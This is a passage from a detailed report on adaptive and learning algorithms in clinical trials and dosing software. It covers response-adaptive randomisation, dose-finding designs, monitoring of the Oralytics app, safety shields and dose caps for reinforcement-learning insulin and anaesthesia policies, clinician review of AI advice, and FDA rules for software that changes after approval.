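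Statisticians disagreed about what this proved. Proschan and Evans cite two analyses of the same 12 babies, one with a p-value of 0.62 and the other with 0.051. The first analysis treats the group sizes as fixed. This discards evidence, since the ECMO group grew large because babies on ECMO were surviving. A large British trial later confirmed that ECMO was better, but investigators largely avoided RAR for the next 20 years.

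Proschan and Evans think trialists were right to avoid response-adaptive randomization (RAR). Robertson and colleagues reply that the urn rule used in the ECMO trial was unstable but is only one of many RAR rules, and that critics often condemn all RAR for the faults of one kind. Both sides agree that the ECMO trial adapted too soon. The usual fix is to start with a "burn-in" period of equal allocation. Proschan and Evans would keep allocation equal for the whole trial.

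They also argue that RAR needs so many extra patients that more people end up on the worse treatment. This is true in their example, where the split is 9:1 for half the trial and 1:9 for the other half. If the split were 9:1 in favour of the better treatment throughout, the trial would need 278 patients to be as precise as a 50/50 trial of 100, but only 28 people would get the worse treatment, compared with 50. So the argument depends on how often RAR favours the wrong treatment.

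Robertson and colleagues simulated 200-patient trials of two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of trials. Tossing a coin for each patient did so in about 7%, and several other response-adaptive randomization (RAR) rules did so in 1% or fewer. But in *Rejoinder* (2023), Robertson, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for one of these, the urn rule, rises to 14% when the success rates are 75% and 85%. Another rarely went wrong partly because it aimed to put only 54% of patients on the better treatment. In a trial of 200, that is eight more patients than an equal split would put there, and it produces about one extra success. When two treatments differ only slightly, then, RAR tends either to risk giving many more patients the worse treatment or to bring little benefit.

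Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Proschan and Evans point to I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial in which 57% of patients on the drug neratinib had HER2-positive tumours, compared with 28% of controls. Neratinib targets HER2, and the trial's design set separate allocation probabilities for different tumour types, so this imbalance was expected. It would bias only an analysis that ignored tumour type.

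Proschan and Evans also warn that staff can infer from a run of assignments to one treatment which treatment is ahead, and that a doctor might then delay enrolling a patient until assignment to the preferred treatment seemed likely. Automated updates that keep staff blinded reduce this risk. The *Rejoinder* cites AWARD-5, a trial of a diabetes drug, as a case where this worked.

The two camps have moved closer on when RAR is worth considering. Most of the successful examples in the *Rejoinder* compare several treatments or doses, begin with a burn-in, update in groups, protect the control group's share of patients and can stop early. In *A Discussion with Michael Proschan on Response-Adaptive Randomization*, an episode of the podcast *In the Interim…*, Proschan and the trial designer Scott Berry discuss possible efficiency gains in trials with many arms. Even in these trials, another feature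 may matter more than RAR. The *Rejoinder* cites the statistician Christopher Jennison's point that a fixed 3:2 split with early stopping may do about as well as a design that also adapts the split.

### REMAP-CAP

Proschan and Evans advise against RAR in long trials and in infectious diseases, where trends are most likely. REMAP-CAP, which tests treatments for severe pneumonia, is a long trial in an infectious disease. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that it has recruited more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals since 2016. The trial compares alternatives within several "domains", such as steroids or antivirals, and nearly half the patients have joined more than one domain. *Operationalisation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 trials* describes how REMAP-CAP used RAR and switched to a pandemic mode when COVID-19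 arrived.

Care for COVID-19 changed quickly in 2020, particularly when doctors adopted dexamethasone. In 2021, the REMAP-CAP trial investigators reported that the arthritis drugs tocilizumab and sarilumab reduced deaths. Hospital mortality was 28% with tocilizumab, 22% with sarilumab and 36% in the control group. Their model adjusted for two-week periods as well as for age, sex and location. Without the adjustment for time, falling mortality could have produced part of the difference between groups. This part of the trial was open-label, meaning staff knew which drug each patient received, but according to *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* it ran in 133 hospitals, so staff at any one of them saw few of the assignments.

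REMAP-CAP shows that a large trial can use response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) during an epidemic and produce results that doctors accept, but not that RAR was the reason for its success. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* notes that RECOVERY, the British trial that established the benefit of dexamethasone, kept its allocation fixed. Recruitment for the dexamethasone comparison took less than three months, and the main outcome was death within 28 days, so an adaptive rule would have had few results to use for much of that time.

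### Finding a dose under a toxicity limit

Researchers testing new cancer drugs often look for the highest dose that causes severe side effects in no more than an agreed share of patients, such as 25%. Two well-known trial designs use all the results so far to choose the next dose. The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, gives patients the dose whose estimated rate of severe side effects is closest to 25%. Escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks published in 1998, allows a dose only if the probability that this rate exceeds 25% is small, commonly no more than 25%.

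In an invented example, investigators are testing four doses and think four patterns of toxicity are equally likely. From the lowest dose to the highest, the toxicity rates are 3%, 6%, 12% and 25%; or 6%, 12%, 25% and 40%; or 12%, 25%, 40% and 60%; or 25%, 40%, 60% and 75%. After three patients receive dose 2, the design reweights each pattern by how well it predicted their reactions and then chooses the next dose.

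| Severe reactions | Estimated toxicity of doses 1, 2 and 3 | Next dose, continual reassessment | Chance that doses 2 and 3 exceed 25% | Next dose, overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 8%, 15%, 26% | 3 | 10%, 30% | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 14%, 25%, 40% | 2 | 33%, 66% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 19%, 33%, 50% | 1 | 60%, 90% | 1 |

Continual reassessment treats 25% as a target, so it can choose a dose with an estimated toxicity of 26%. Overdose control treats 25% more like a ceiling, so it is slower to reach a useful dose. Neither design would stop this trial, even if all three patients reacted. The estimate for dose 1 would then be only 22%, because none of the four patterns puts that dose's toxicity above 25%. Investigators therefore need to include patterns in which every dose is too toxic, along with a rule for stopping if one of these becomes likely.

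A population shift can lead both designs to keep giving a dose that is too toxic for the new patients. Suppose 20 fairly fit patients have received dose 3 and four have had severe reactions. The trial then starts to enrol frailer patients, and two of the first three have severe reactions. Pooling all 23 patients' results gives dose 3 an estimated toxicity of 27% and a 24% chance of exceeding the limit, so both designs would keep giving it. The frail patients' results alone would give an estimate of 46%, which would lead continual reassessment to step down to dose 2 and overdose control to dose 1. Estimating toxicity separately for each group would reveal the problem, provided the investigators had recorded which patients were frail.

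Bandits with safety constraints also take benefit into account. A typical version calculates an upper confidence bound on each dose's toxicity, excludes doses whose bound is above the limit, and chooses the most promising of the rest. With a 25% limit, a dose is excluded if 1 of 10 patients has reacted to it, because the 95% upper bound is 39%, but allowed if 4 of 40 have, because the bound is then 21%. An untried dose has no data of its own, so the bandit can reach it only by assuming something about how toxicity rises with dose. In 2020, Shen and colleagues published a dose-finding bandit that aims to maximise total benefit while keeping within the toxicity limit with high probability. As with conservative bandits, such guarantees usually depend on rates staying constant.

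### Guidance on adaptive and Bayesian trials

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common standards, endorsed its draft E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), on 25 June 2025. The guideline covers confirmatory trials whose sponsors plan in advance how interim results may change the design. European consultation closed on 30 November 2025, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that companies mostly praised the draft but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more fully than conventional ones. E20 still appears to be a draft, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels its copy, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), "Not for implementation".

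In January 2026 the FDA also published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Bayesian methods start from a prior and update it with data, as Thompson sampling does. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that sponsors should define success explicitly, justify their priors, and show in advance how the design performs, often by simulation. Sponsors of a trial that uses RAR could use those simulations to test how the design performs as the patient population changes. Both drafts concern drugs and biological products, so they do not settle how regulators should treat dosing software that keeps learning.

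### When the learning policy is the treatment

In the trials above, the learning algorithm is part of the trial's design, and doctors get a fixed answer when the trial ends. Researchers in digital health have tested policies that learn as part of the treatment itself. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes one example, HeartSteps, which decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity.

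Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, has one of the best-documented policies of this kind. Twice a day, it decides whether to send a message encouraging the user to brush. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 people used the app for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. A smoothed form of Thompson sampling set the probability of each message based on the time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and whether the person had opened the app. The algorithm updated this rule every Sunday using data from all participants. Its reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for sending messages that might make later ones less effective.

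*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prepared for failures. They kept the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1, so that the data would always include both sending and not sending. They classed a problem as red if it could harm participants' experience or ruin the data, yellow if it only stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green if it needed only documentation. Staff checked every day that nobody was getting too many or too few messages.

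The team also specified three fallbacks in advance and ended up using all of them. In one, the software planned the next 70 days of messages each morning, so a phone that lost contact would still have a schedule to follow.

| Failure | Fallback | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is down, or a new schedule does not reach the phone | Follow the last schedule saved on the phone | Two outages of two days each, affecting 23 and 24 people |
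| The algorithm cannot build a schedule | Send each message with probability 0.5 | Three database failures, affecting one, one and five people |
| Data are missing or malformed | Store them, but leave them out of the weekly update | App data unavailable on eight days, for one person each day |

The team had not yet found the cause of the database failures when Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) wrote *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. Sending a message at random is a reasonable fallback because a badly chosen message does little harm, but an insulin policy would need to fall back on usual care.

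Some failures got past the automated checks. Staff noticed on their dashboard that few participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had not waited long enough for its output and had sent some phones a blank schedule. The team classed this as green even though some participants had lost their treatment, which suggests that the classification gave too much weight to whether the algorithm was at fault. A separate engineering error made the data from seven participants unusable.

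A worse kind of error occurred in MiWaves, a similar 30-day trial with 122 young adults who used cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody passed this on to the algorithm, and some people received decisions meant for someone else. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that the team fixed this within a day. A day could be too long if the algorithm were choosing drug doses. The MiWaves system also crashed twice because it ran out of memory. The team then added an alert, which later caught the same problem before it caused another crash.

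To test whether Oralytics's apparent learning could be due to chance, Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulator in which messages had no effect in a given situation. In the real trial, the algorithm had found stronger evidence than chance could explain that evening messages helped people who brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. Morning messages also seemed to help a similar group, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

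Oralytics timed its messages by the brushing times people gave when they enrolled. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later found that when a person both received a message and brushed in the same half-day, the brushing came first 47.6% of the time. About a quarter of all messages therefore arrived too late to affect the brushing they were meant to improve. None of the monitoring could have detected this, because nothing had malfunctioned. The algorithm updated its rule every week, but it could only choose whether to send a message, so it could not correct the timing.

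In a follow-up trial, the team now learns each person's brushing times and sends messages with a fixed probability of 0.5. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59% of the scheduled times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 49% for the times people had given. In the earlier trial's data, the new method did worse than the old one for a participant with very irregular habits.

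## Blocking unsafe actions at the time of use

A policy trained to stay within a safety limit can still recommend a dangerous dose to a patient unlike those it learned from. Developers can add a shield, which checks each recommendation as the policy makes it and blocks, changes or penalises the unsafe ones.

### Constrained policies in new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well constrained policies perform on new patients. The patients were simulated children, adolescents and adults who had type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump, type 2 and a pump, or type 2 and no pump. Every five minutes, a policy could recommend insulin, carbohydrate, both or neither. Kwon and colleagues used each of eight constrained algorithms to train policies on one patient per group, then tested the policies, without retraining,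 on the other nine patients in the group.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept time in range above 80% and the risk index below 5 on the training patients, but none of the seven met either standard on the new patients. (The index uses the same function of glucose as RL-DITR's reward, but a higher value is worse.) With constrained policy optimisation (CPO), time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7% and the risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. The other six lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, achieved only 37% time in range on the training patients, so the change of patients did not cause its failure.

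The limit in training applied to a penalty score, whereas the reported results are time in range and the risk index. These results therefore show that good glucose control did not carry over, but they do not count breaches of the limit.

Training on a single patient probably explains much of the fall. Constrained training controls average harm across the patients it uses, so training on one patient gives no assurance about others. The policies could not observe a patient's insulin sensitivity, and they never had to infer it during training because they trained on the same person throughout. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to imitate a shortage of data, but they trained no policy on several patients for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the loss would remain with more patients. Zubia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*,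 found that preparing a policy for changed conditions during training helped it stay safe in a new environment. A policy trained on thousands of hospital records would probably lose less than ten points in similar patients. It could lose more in patients who had started a steroid or caught an infection, neither of which the simulator included.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues' shield works on the probabilities that the policy gives to each combination of insulin and carbohydrate:

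1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield forces rescue carbohydrate, typically 15 grams, and blocks insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecast. Close to the threshold, small forecasting errors could trigger repeated and unnecessary rescue snacks.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the insulin doses that the policy favours most, pairs each with every carbohydrate amount, and forecasts glucose for each pair.
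4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is stricter than 180.
5. The software chooses a treatment using the adjusted probabilities. If the forecasts raise no concern, they change nothing.

Another rule discourages all but the two lowest insulin settings when glucose is between 70 and 180. The simulator also rejected any insulin dose when the sensor reading was below 70, which gave some protection in the range where the shield makes no forecasts.

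The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about such margins. Let ε be the margin, and suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε too high at any point in the forecast period. If the shield permits only doses whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then:

P(glucose stays at or above 70) ≥ 1 − α

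If the lowest forecast glucose value is 83 and the forecast is at most 10 too high, true glucose cannot fall below 73.

The result depends on α, which Kwon and colleagues do not report. They set the margin at about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. That error is hard to reconcile with a further analysis of unseen test data, in which the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL in children with type 1. If the errors in children followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the forecast would have about a 40% chance of being more than 10 mg/dL too high at any given moment.

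The proof limits the chance that the shield permits a dose *and* a low follows. The risk among permitted doses can be much higher. Suppose a certain dose always causes a low, and the forecaster fails to predict it 5% of the time. The theorem holds with α at 5%, but a low follows every time the shield permits that dose. The bound also covers only one decision, and the policy makes 288 a day.

A population shift can invalidate the assumption about forecast error. The forecaster adapts to each patient by combining learned glucose curves to fit recent readings, but this reduced its average error by only 1% to 10% compared with using one combination for everyone with the same type of diabetes. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. Stopping a steroid could too, because the forecaster would take time to adjust, as would an insulin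 pump's estimate of daily need.

### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

The shield makes an unsafe dose less likely but does not rule it out. Kwon and colleagues subtracted a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged dose's probability. In a hypothetical example, a policy gives a 60% probability to 4 units of insulin and 40% to smaller doses, and the shield flags the 4 units. A penalty of 5 divides the 60% by about 148, and rescaling the probabilities to total 100% then gives the flagged dose a probability of 1%. Over 100 such decisions, the chance of giving it at least once is 63%. With a penalty of 15, its probability at each decision is less than one in a million.

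If the policy had assigned a probability of 99.9% to the 4-unit dose, a penalty of 5 would still leave an 87% chance of giving it. When the shield flags every pair it has checked, it penalizes them all equally, and probability shifts towards doses for which it made no forecast. The theorem does not cover those doses or the flagged ones.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes soft constraints, which only discourage unsafe actions, from probabilistic and hard guarantees. To enforce a hard limit such as "never more than 10 units at once", software must remove prohibited doses from the available choices or replace them before the patient receives them. Guaranteeing a safe state as well as a permitted action requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, and a safe action must be available at every step. Because no such model of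 a patient exists and injected insulin cannot be taken back, developers can give a hard guarantee about the dose but not about the patient's glucose.

### Gains, remaining lows and fixed rules

The forecasting shield helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where it raised time in range by 13.5 percentage points with CPO, to 95.1%, and by 14.2 points with PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, to 93.0%. The largest gain in type 1 diabetes was about 8 points, and gains in type 2 without a pump ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points. Each policy was trained on a single patient, but the forecaster was probably trained on more, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

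Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules. It forced carbohydrate intake when glucose was below 70, blocked insulin doses when glucose was below 100 and falling, and forced a correction dose when glucose was above 250 unless at least 2 units of earlier insulin were still active. The table gives their results for type 1 diabetes, averaged over the age groups.

| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Risk index | Rate of lows (below 70) | Rate of highs (above 180) |
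|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 4.8 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 6.0 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | Forecasts | 86.9% | 3.2 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | Forecasts | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The forecasting shield gave the best overall glucose control, but the fixed rules prevented more lows. A hospital with a 5% limit on lows would have to reject CPO with the forecasting shield and accept it with the fixed rules, despite the extra highs. The fixed rules caused swings because a forced correction could push glucose too low, triggering a forced snack that raised it again.

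These results are weak evidence about the low-glucose cut-offs in commercial pumps. The fixed-rule shield could block extra doses, but the simulator kept delivering background insulin, which a real pump can also stop.

Neither shield could make a bad policy perform well. With the forecast-based shield, PCPO's time in range was only 35% in type 1 diabetes and 44% in type 2 with a pump. The shield adjusts the weight the policy gives each dose, so it can do little if the policy gives bad doses much more weight. In patients without a pump, the fixed rules helped PCPO slightly more than forecasts did (47% against 45%).

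The forecasting shield intervened in 17% to 34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm. At that rate, the policy and shield together amount to a different policy, so developers need to test them together. The shield also made the software run 30 to 40 times slower, which matters less when decisions are five minutes apart than it would in robotics.

### Dose caps, projection and abstention

A fixed dose cap does not rely on a forecast, so a forecasting error cannot make it fail. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline RL policy with built-in caps for two anaesthetic drugs, trained on records of 614 episodes of anaesthesia in burn patients aged 65 or over. The software limits propofol to 100 micrograms per kilogram per minute and ketamine to 20. Within any five minutes, the rate may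 change by at most 20 for propofol and 5 for ketamine.

The software enforces these limits by projection, which replaces a forbidden dose with the nearest allowed one. If the policy recommends a propofol dose of 112, the patient gets 100. If ketamine is running at 6 and the policy recommends 14, the rate rises to 11.

The policy broke a hard limit 4.2% of the time without projection and never with it. Projection guarantees that result mathematically, regardless of how the patients fared. Yuan and colleagues partly credit their cautious training method, but the comparison policy used the same method without projection, so projection must have made the difference. Some of the limits may also have had no effect, because the policy could already change propofol by only 15 at a time and could not recommend more than 20 of ketamine.

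Projection, which changes an unsafe dose to the nearest allowed one, suits a recommendation that is slightly too high. But if a faulty blood-pressure reading leads the policy to recommend three times the maximum dose, projection still gives the maximum. Switching to a fallback, such as the usual starting dose, would be safer. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than the alternatives, but they tested this on a simulated pendulum and a small drone.

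A limit on how fast a dose can change can be dangerous because, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the limit applies to cuts as well as increases. If blood pressure collapsed in a patient receiving propofol at a rate of 80, the software would need at least four steps to bring the rate to zero under this limit alone, and six under the policy's own maximum change of 15. With a step every five minutes, the sixth would come 25 minutes after the first, whereas a clinician could stop the infusion at once. It would make more sense to limit only increases and let the software cut the dose freely, at least for drugs that are safe to stop suddenly.

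Caps also block only the dangers that someone has listed. Yuan and colleagues still counted 2.1% of the policy's actions as unsafe with projection, compared with 8.1% without it and 6.8% for a policy that imitated clinicians. They do not define "unsafe" for this count.

Their software can also abstain. It calculates a confidence score from the uncertainty of its forecasts, the amount of recent data, and the disagreement among several estimates of each dose's value. If the score is below 2.5 out of 5, the software withholds its recommendation and lists the missing data, such as a blood test from the past 12 hours. It abstained at 7.3% of decision steps, which is about twice in a two-and-a-half-hour operation if decisions come every five minutes.

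Yuan and colleagues do not show that the withheld recommendations were worse than the others. Their forecasts were least accurate for patients aged 85 or over and for those with burns covering at least 40% of the body, so a good abstention rule would withhold advice more often for these groups. The paper does not report whether its rule did so. A population shift should lower confidence only if it makes the inputs look unfamiliar. Abstaining also has consequences, because the infusion continues at its current rate until someone changes it.

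All these results come from past records and a learned model of patients. Yuan and colleagues did not use the policy to treat anyone.

### Clinicians as the last check

When software abstains or makes a mistake, developers usually rely on a clinician to step in. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward where a mannequin was the patient and a researcher played the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice and made it unsafe for two patients. They also asked each physician whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

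Physicians would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. For 92%, they would have either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior or second opinion, which leaves about six that they would have missed. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Doctors disagree widely about doses in sepsis, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable, but stopping so many would be a serious burden in practice. If only 1% of recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones in every 1,000.

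The test was easier than real work because a third of the advice was unsafe, the physicians had no time pressure, and each patient required only one decision. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. A fixed cap would catch many extreme overdoses anyway. Clinicians matter most for errors within the caps, such as a dose that is ordinary for most patients but wrong for a particular one. The experiment did not test how well clinicians spot those errors.

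Clinicians seem less likely to catch subtler errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. The same study cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, so the problem varies with the task and the people.

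Colleagues can also weaken the check. In the intensive care simulation, the nurse followed a script to challenge each physician once over an unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, then accepted treatment they had planned to stop.

Explanations may not help either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases of sepsis. Seeing an AI suggestion shifted the average fluid prescription by 90 mL an hour, and seeing the suggestion with a list of its most influential inputs shifted it by 85 mL. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely than others.

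High acceptance in real use is hard to interpret. Physicians in the iNCDSS insulin trial adopted almost every recommendation, which could mean that the advice was good or that they had stopped checking it carefully. A hospital could check whether physicians are still reviewing the advice by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and intercepting it before it reaches a patient.

A clinician is most useful as a check when they know something the software does not, such as that a patient has refused dinner or is about to go to surgery. To use that knowledge, they have to look beyond the recommendation. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of the physicians in their study and found that unsafe advice made them look longer at the AI screen but did not make them look longer at the patient, the monitor or the chart.

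## Getting permission for a policy that will change

Whether US software needs a regulator's permission also depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support for health professionals is not a medical device, so developers can sell and change it without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most dosing policies don't qualify for this exemption.

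### When dosing software is a medical device

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
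3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Repeated finger-prick tests fall between the two. The agency treats repeated troponin tests over 24 hours as a pattern, but its examples of exempt software include a program that suggests several intravenous fluids based on daily blood tests. An insulin policy that uses seven glucose readings a day is probably closer to the troponin example.

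A policy that recommends 22 units of insulin would also fail the third condition, because it gives a specific treatment instruction instead of options. The FDA does not intend to enforce this condition if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. An insulin policy is unlikely to qualify, since 20 or 24 units might also be reasonable.

The fourth condition excludes software for urgent decisions, because a clinician would have little time to review the advice. The FDA lists sepsis alarms as devices partly for this reason, and a policy that adjusts vasopressors during septic shock would presumably be a device too. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device. The FDA's example is a calculator that people with diabetes use to work out their mealtime insulin dose.

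The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. In December 2019, it put software that automatically calculates and controls insulin doses in class II, the middle one, subject to "special controls". These include clinical data that represent the intended users, a study of how people use the device, and secure communication with the sensor and pump. The FDA can also require developers to collect data after the software goes on sale. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* shows that software that uses continuous glucose readings to recommend changes in insulin treatment is also in class II.

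Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another submission. The FDA (2025) took almost six months to clear a submission for the Omnipod 5 dosing algorithm, from 10 June to 3 December 2025. If a developer had filed an insulin-dosing update in early July 2020, as dexamethasone use was spreading, a review of that length would have ended in late December.

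### Permission in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid this delay. The FDA reviews the planned changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section also lets the FDA require manufacturers to meet performance standards for each change and to notify users if the device does not work as intended.

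Section 515C covers every kind of device, and plans are optional, as agency staff explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
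- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it. It sets the pass mark for each test in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest released version. Comparing it with the original helps reveal a gradual loss of performance over repeated updates. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and not release that version.

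A manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. But repeated attempts need strict rules, because an unsafe version with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The FDA also asks manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

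### A plan for the insulin policy

Suppose a company sells a locked insulin policy for adults on general hospital wards, and a clinician approves every dose. The safety limits are the ones set earlier: lows (below 54 mg/dL) on no more than 2% of patient-days overall, 1.5% without kidney impairment and 4.5% with it. A plan might look like this:

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain twice a year on new patients. Record the steroid dose instead of only "yes" or "no". Adjust doses for kidney impairment at individual hospitals. |
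| Protocol: data | Use recent records from every participating hospital, and keep some hospitals' records for testing only. |
| Protocol: retraining | Start on a fixed date, or earlier if the patient mix changes by a stated amount. Keep the same dose caps. |
| Protocol: testing | Show with 95% confidence that the rate of lows is below all three limits. Check that time in range has not fallen. |
| Protocol: release | Tell clinicians what changed, show the version number beside each dose, and keep the previous version available. |
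| Impact assessment | Consider whether higher doses for patients on steroids could cause lows when the steroid stops, and how the three changes might interact. |

The test is the hardest part to carry out. A company that retrains tumour-detection software can run the new version on stored scans, because the software's answer does not affect whether a tumour was there. But stored records cannot directly show what would have happened if a patient had received a different insulin dose. Off-policy evaluation can estimate this, but it has all the weaknesses described for sepsis policies.

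The company could first run the new version silently and compare its doses with those in use. This would reveal a sudden jump in doses but not the harm the new doses would cause. To count lows, clinicians would have to give patients the new doses. If the version had not yet passed its test, this would probably count as a clinical investigation, with its own rules on ethical review and consent.

The tests also require many patient-days of data. Suppose the new version causes low blood sugar on 1% of patient-days without kidney impairment and 4% of patient-days with it. For an 80% chance of passing each group's test, the company would need roughly 3,200 patient-days from the first group and 10,000 from the second, even if every day were independent. A hospital that has 20 insulin patients with kidney impairment at any time would take about 500 days to collect the 10,000. Retraining twice a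 year would therefore require data from several hospitals or a less demanding test for that group.

The closest example in the FDA guidance is software that recommends ventilator settings. The hypothetical manufacturer originally had too little data on patients with a particular condition, so it retrains the software for them. The manufacturer then checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, using criteria set in advance, and releases the new version only at the relevant hospitals. The guidance does not explain how to collect those outcomes before release, which would be the main difficulty for the insulin company too.

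### Changes the plan cannot cover

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use and should normally keep it within its indications, which specify the patients and conditions it is for. The insulin company could not use its plan to start treating children or patients in intensive care, or to remove the clinician's approval. Each of these changes would need a new submission.

This restriction matters most when the patient population shifts. For example, if the policy's indications include patients on steroids, the company can retrain it under the plan as more of them arrive. If the indications exclude these patients, as the training data for RL-DITR did, the company must go back to the FDA before extending the policy to them.

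The manufacturer must also follow its own protocol. In another version of the ventilator example, the company makes a change listed in its plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. This departs from the protocol, so the company needs a new submission. If a company releases a significant change outside its plan, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction.

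Changing the plan usually requires a submission too, so the company has to foresee useful changes before the regulator authorises the device. A company writing its plan in 2019 would not have listed a COVID-19 steroid protocol, but it could have included a general provision for retraining when insulin needs rose across a ward.

### Automatic updates and released updates

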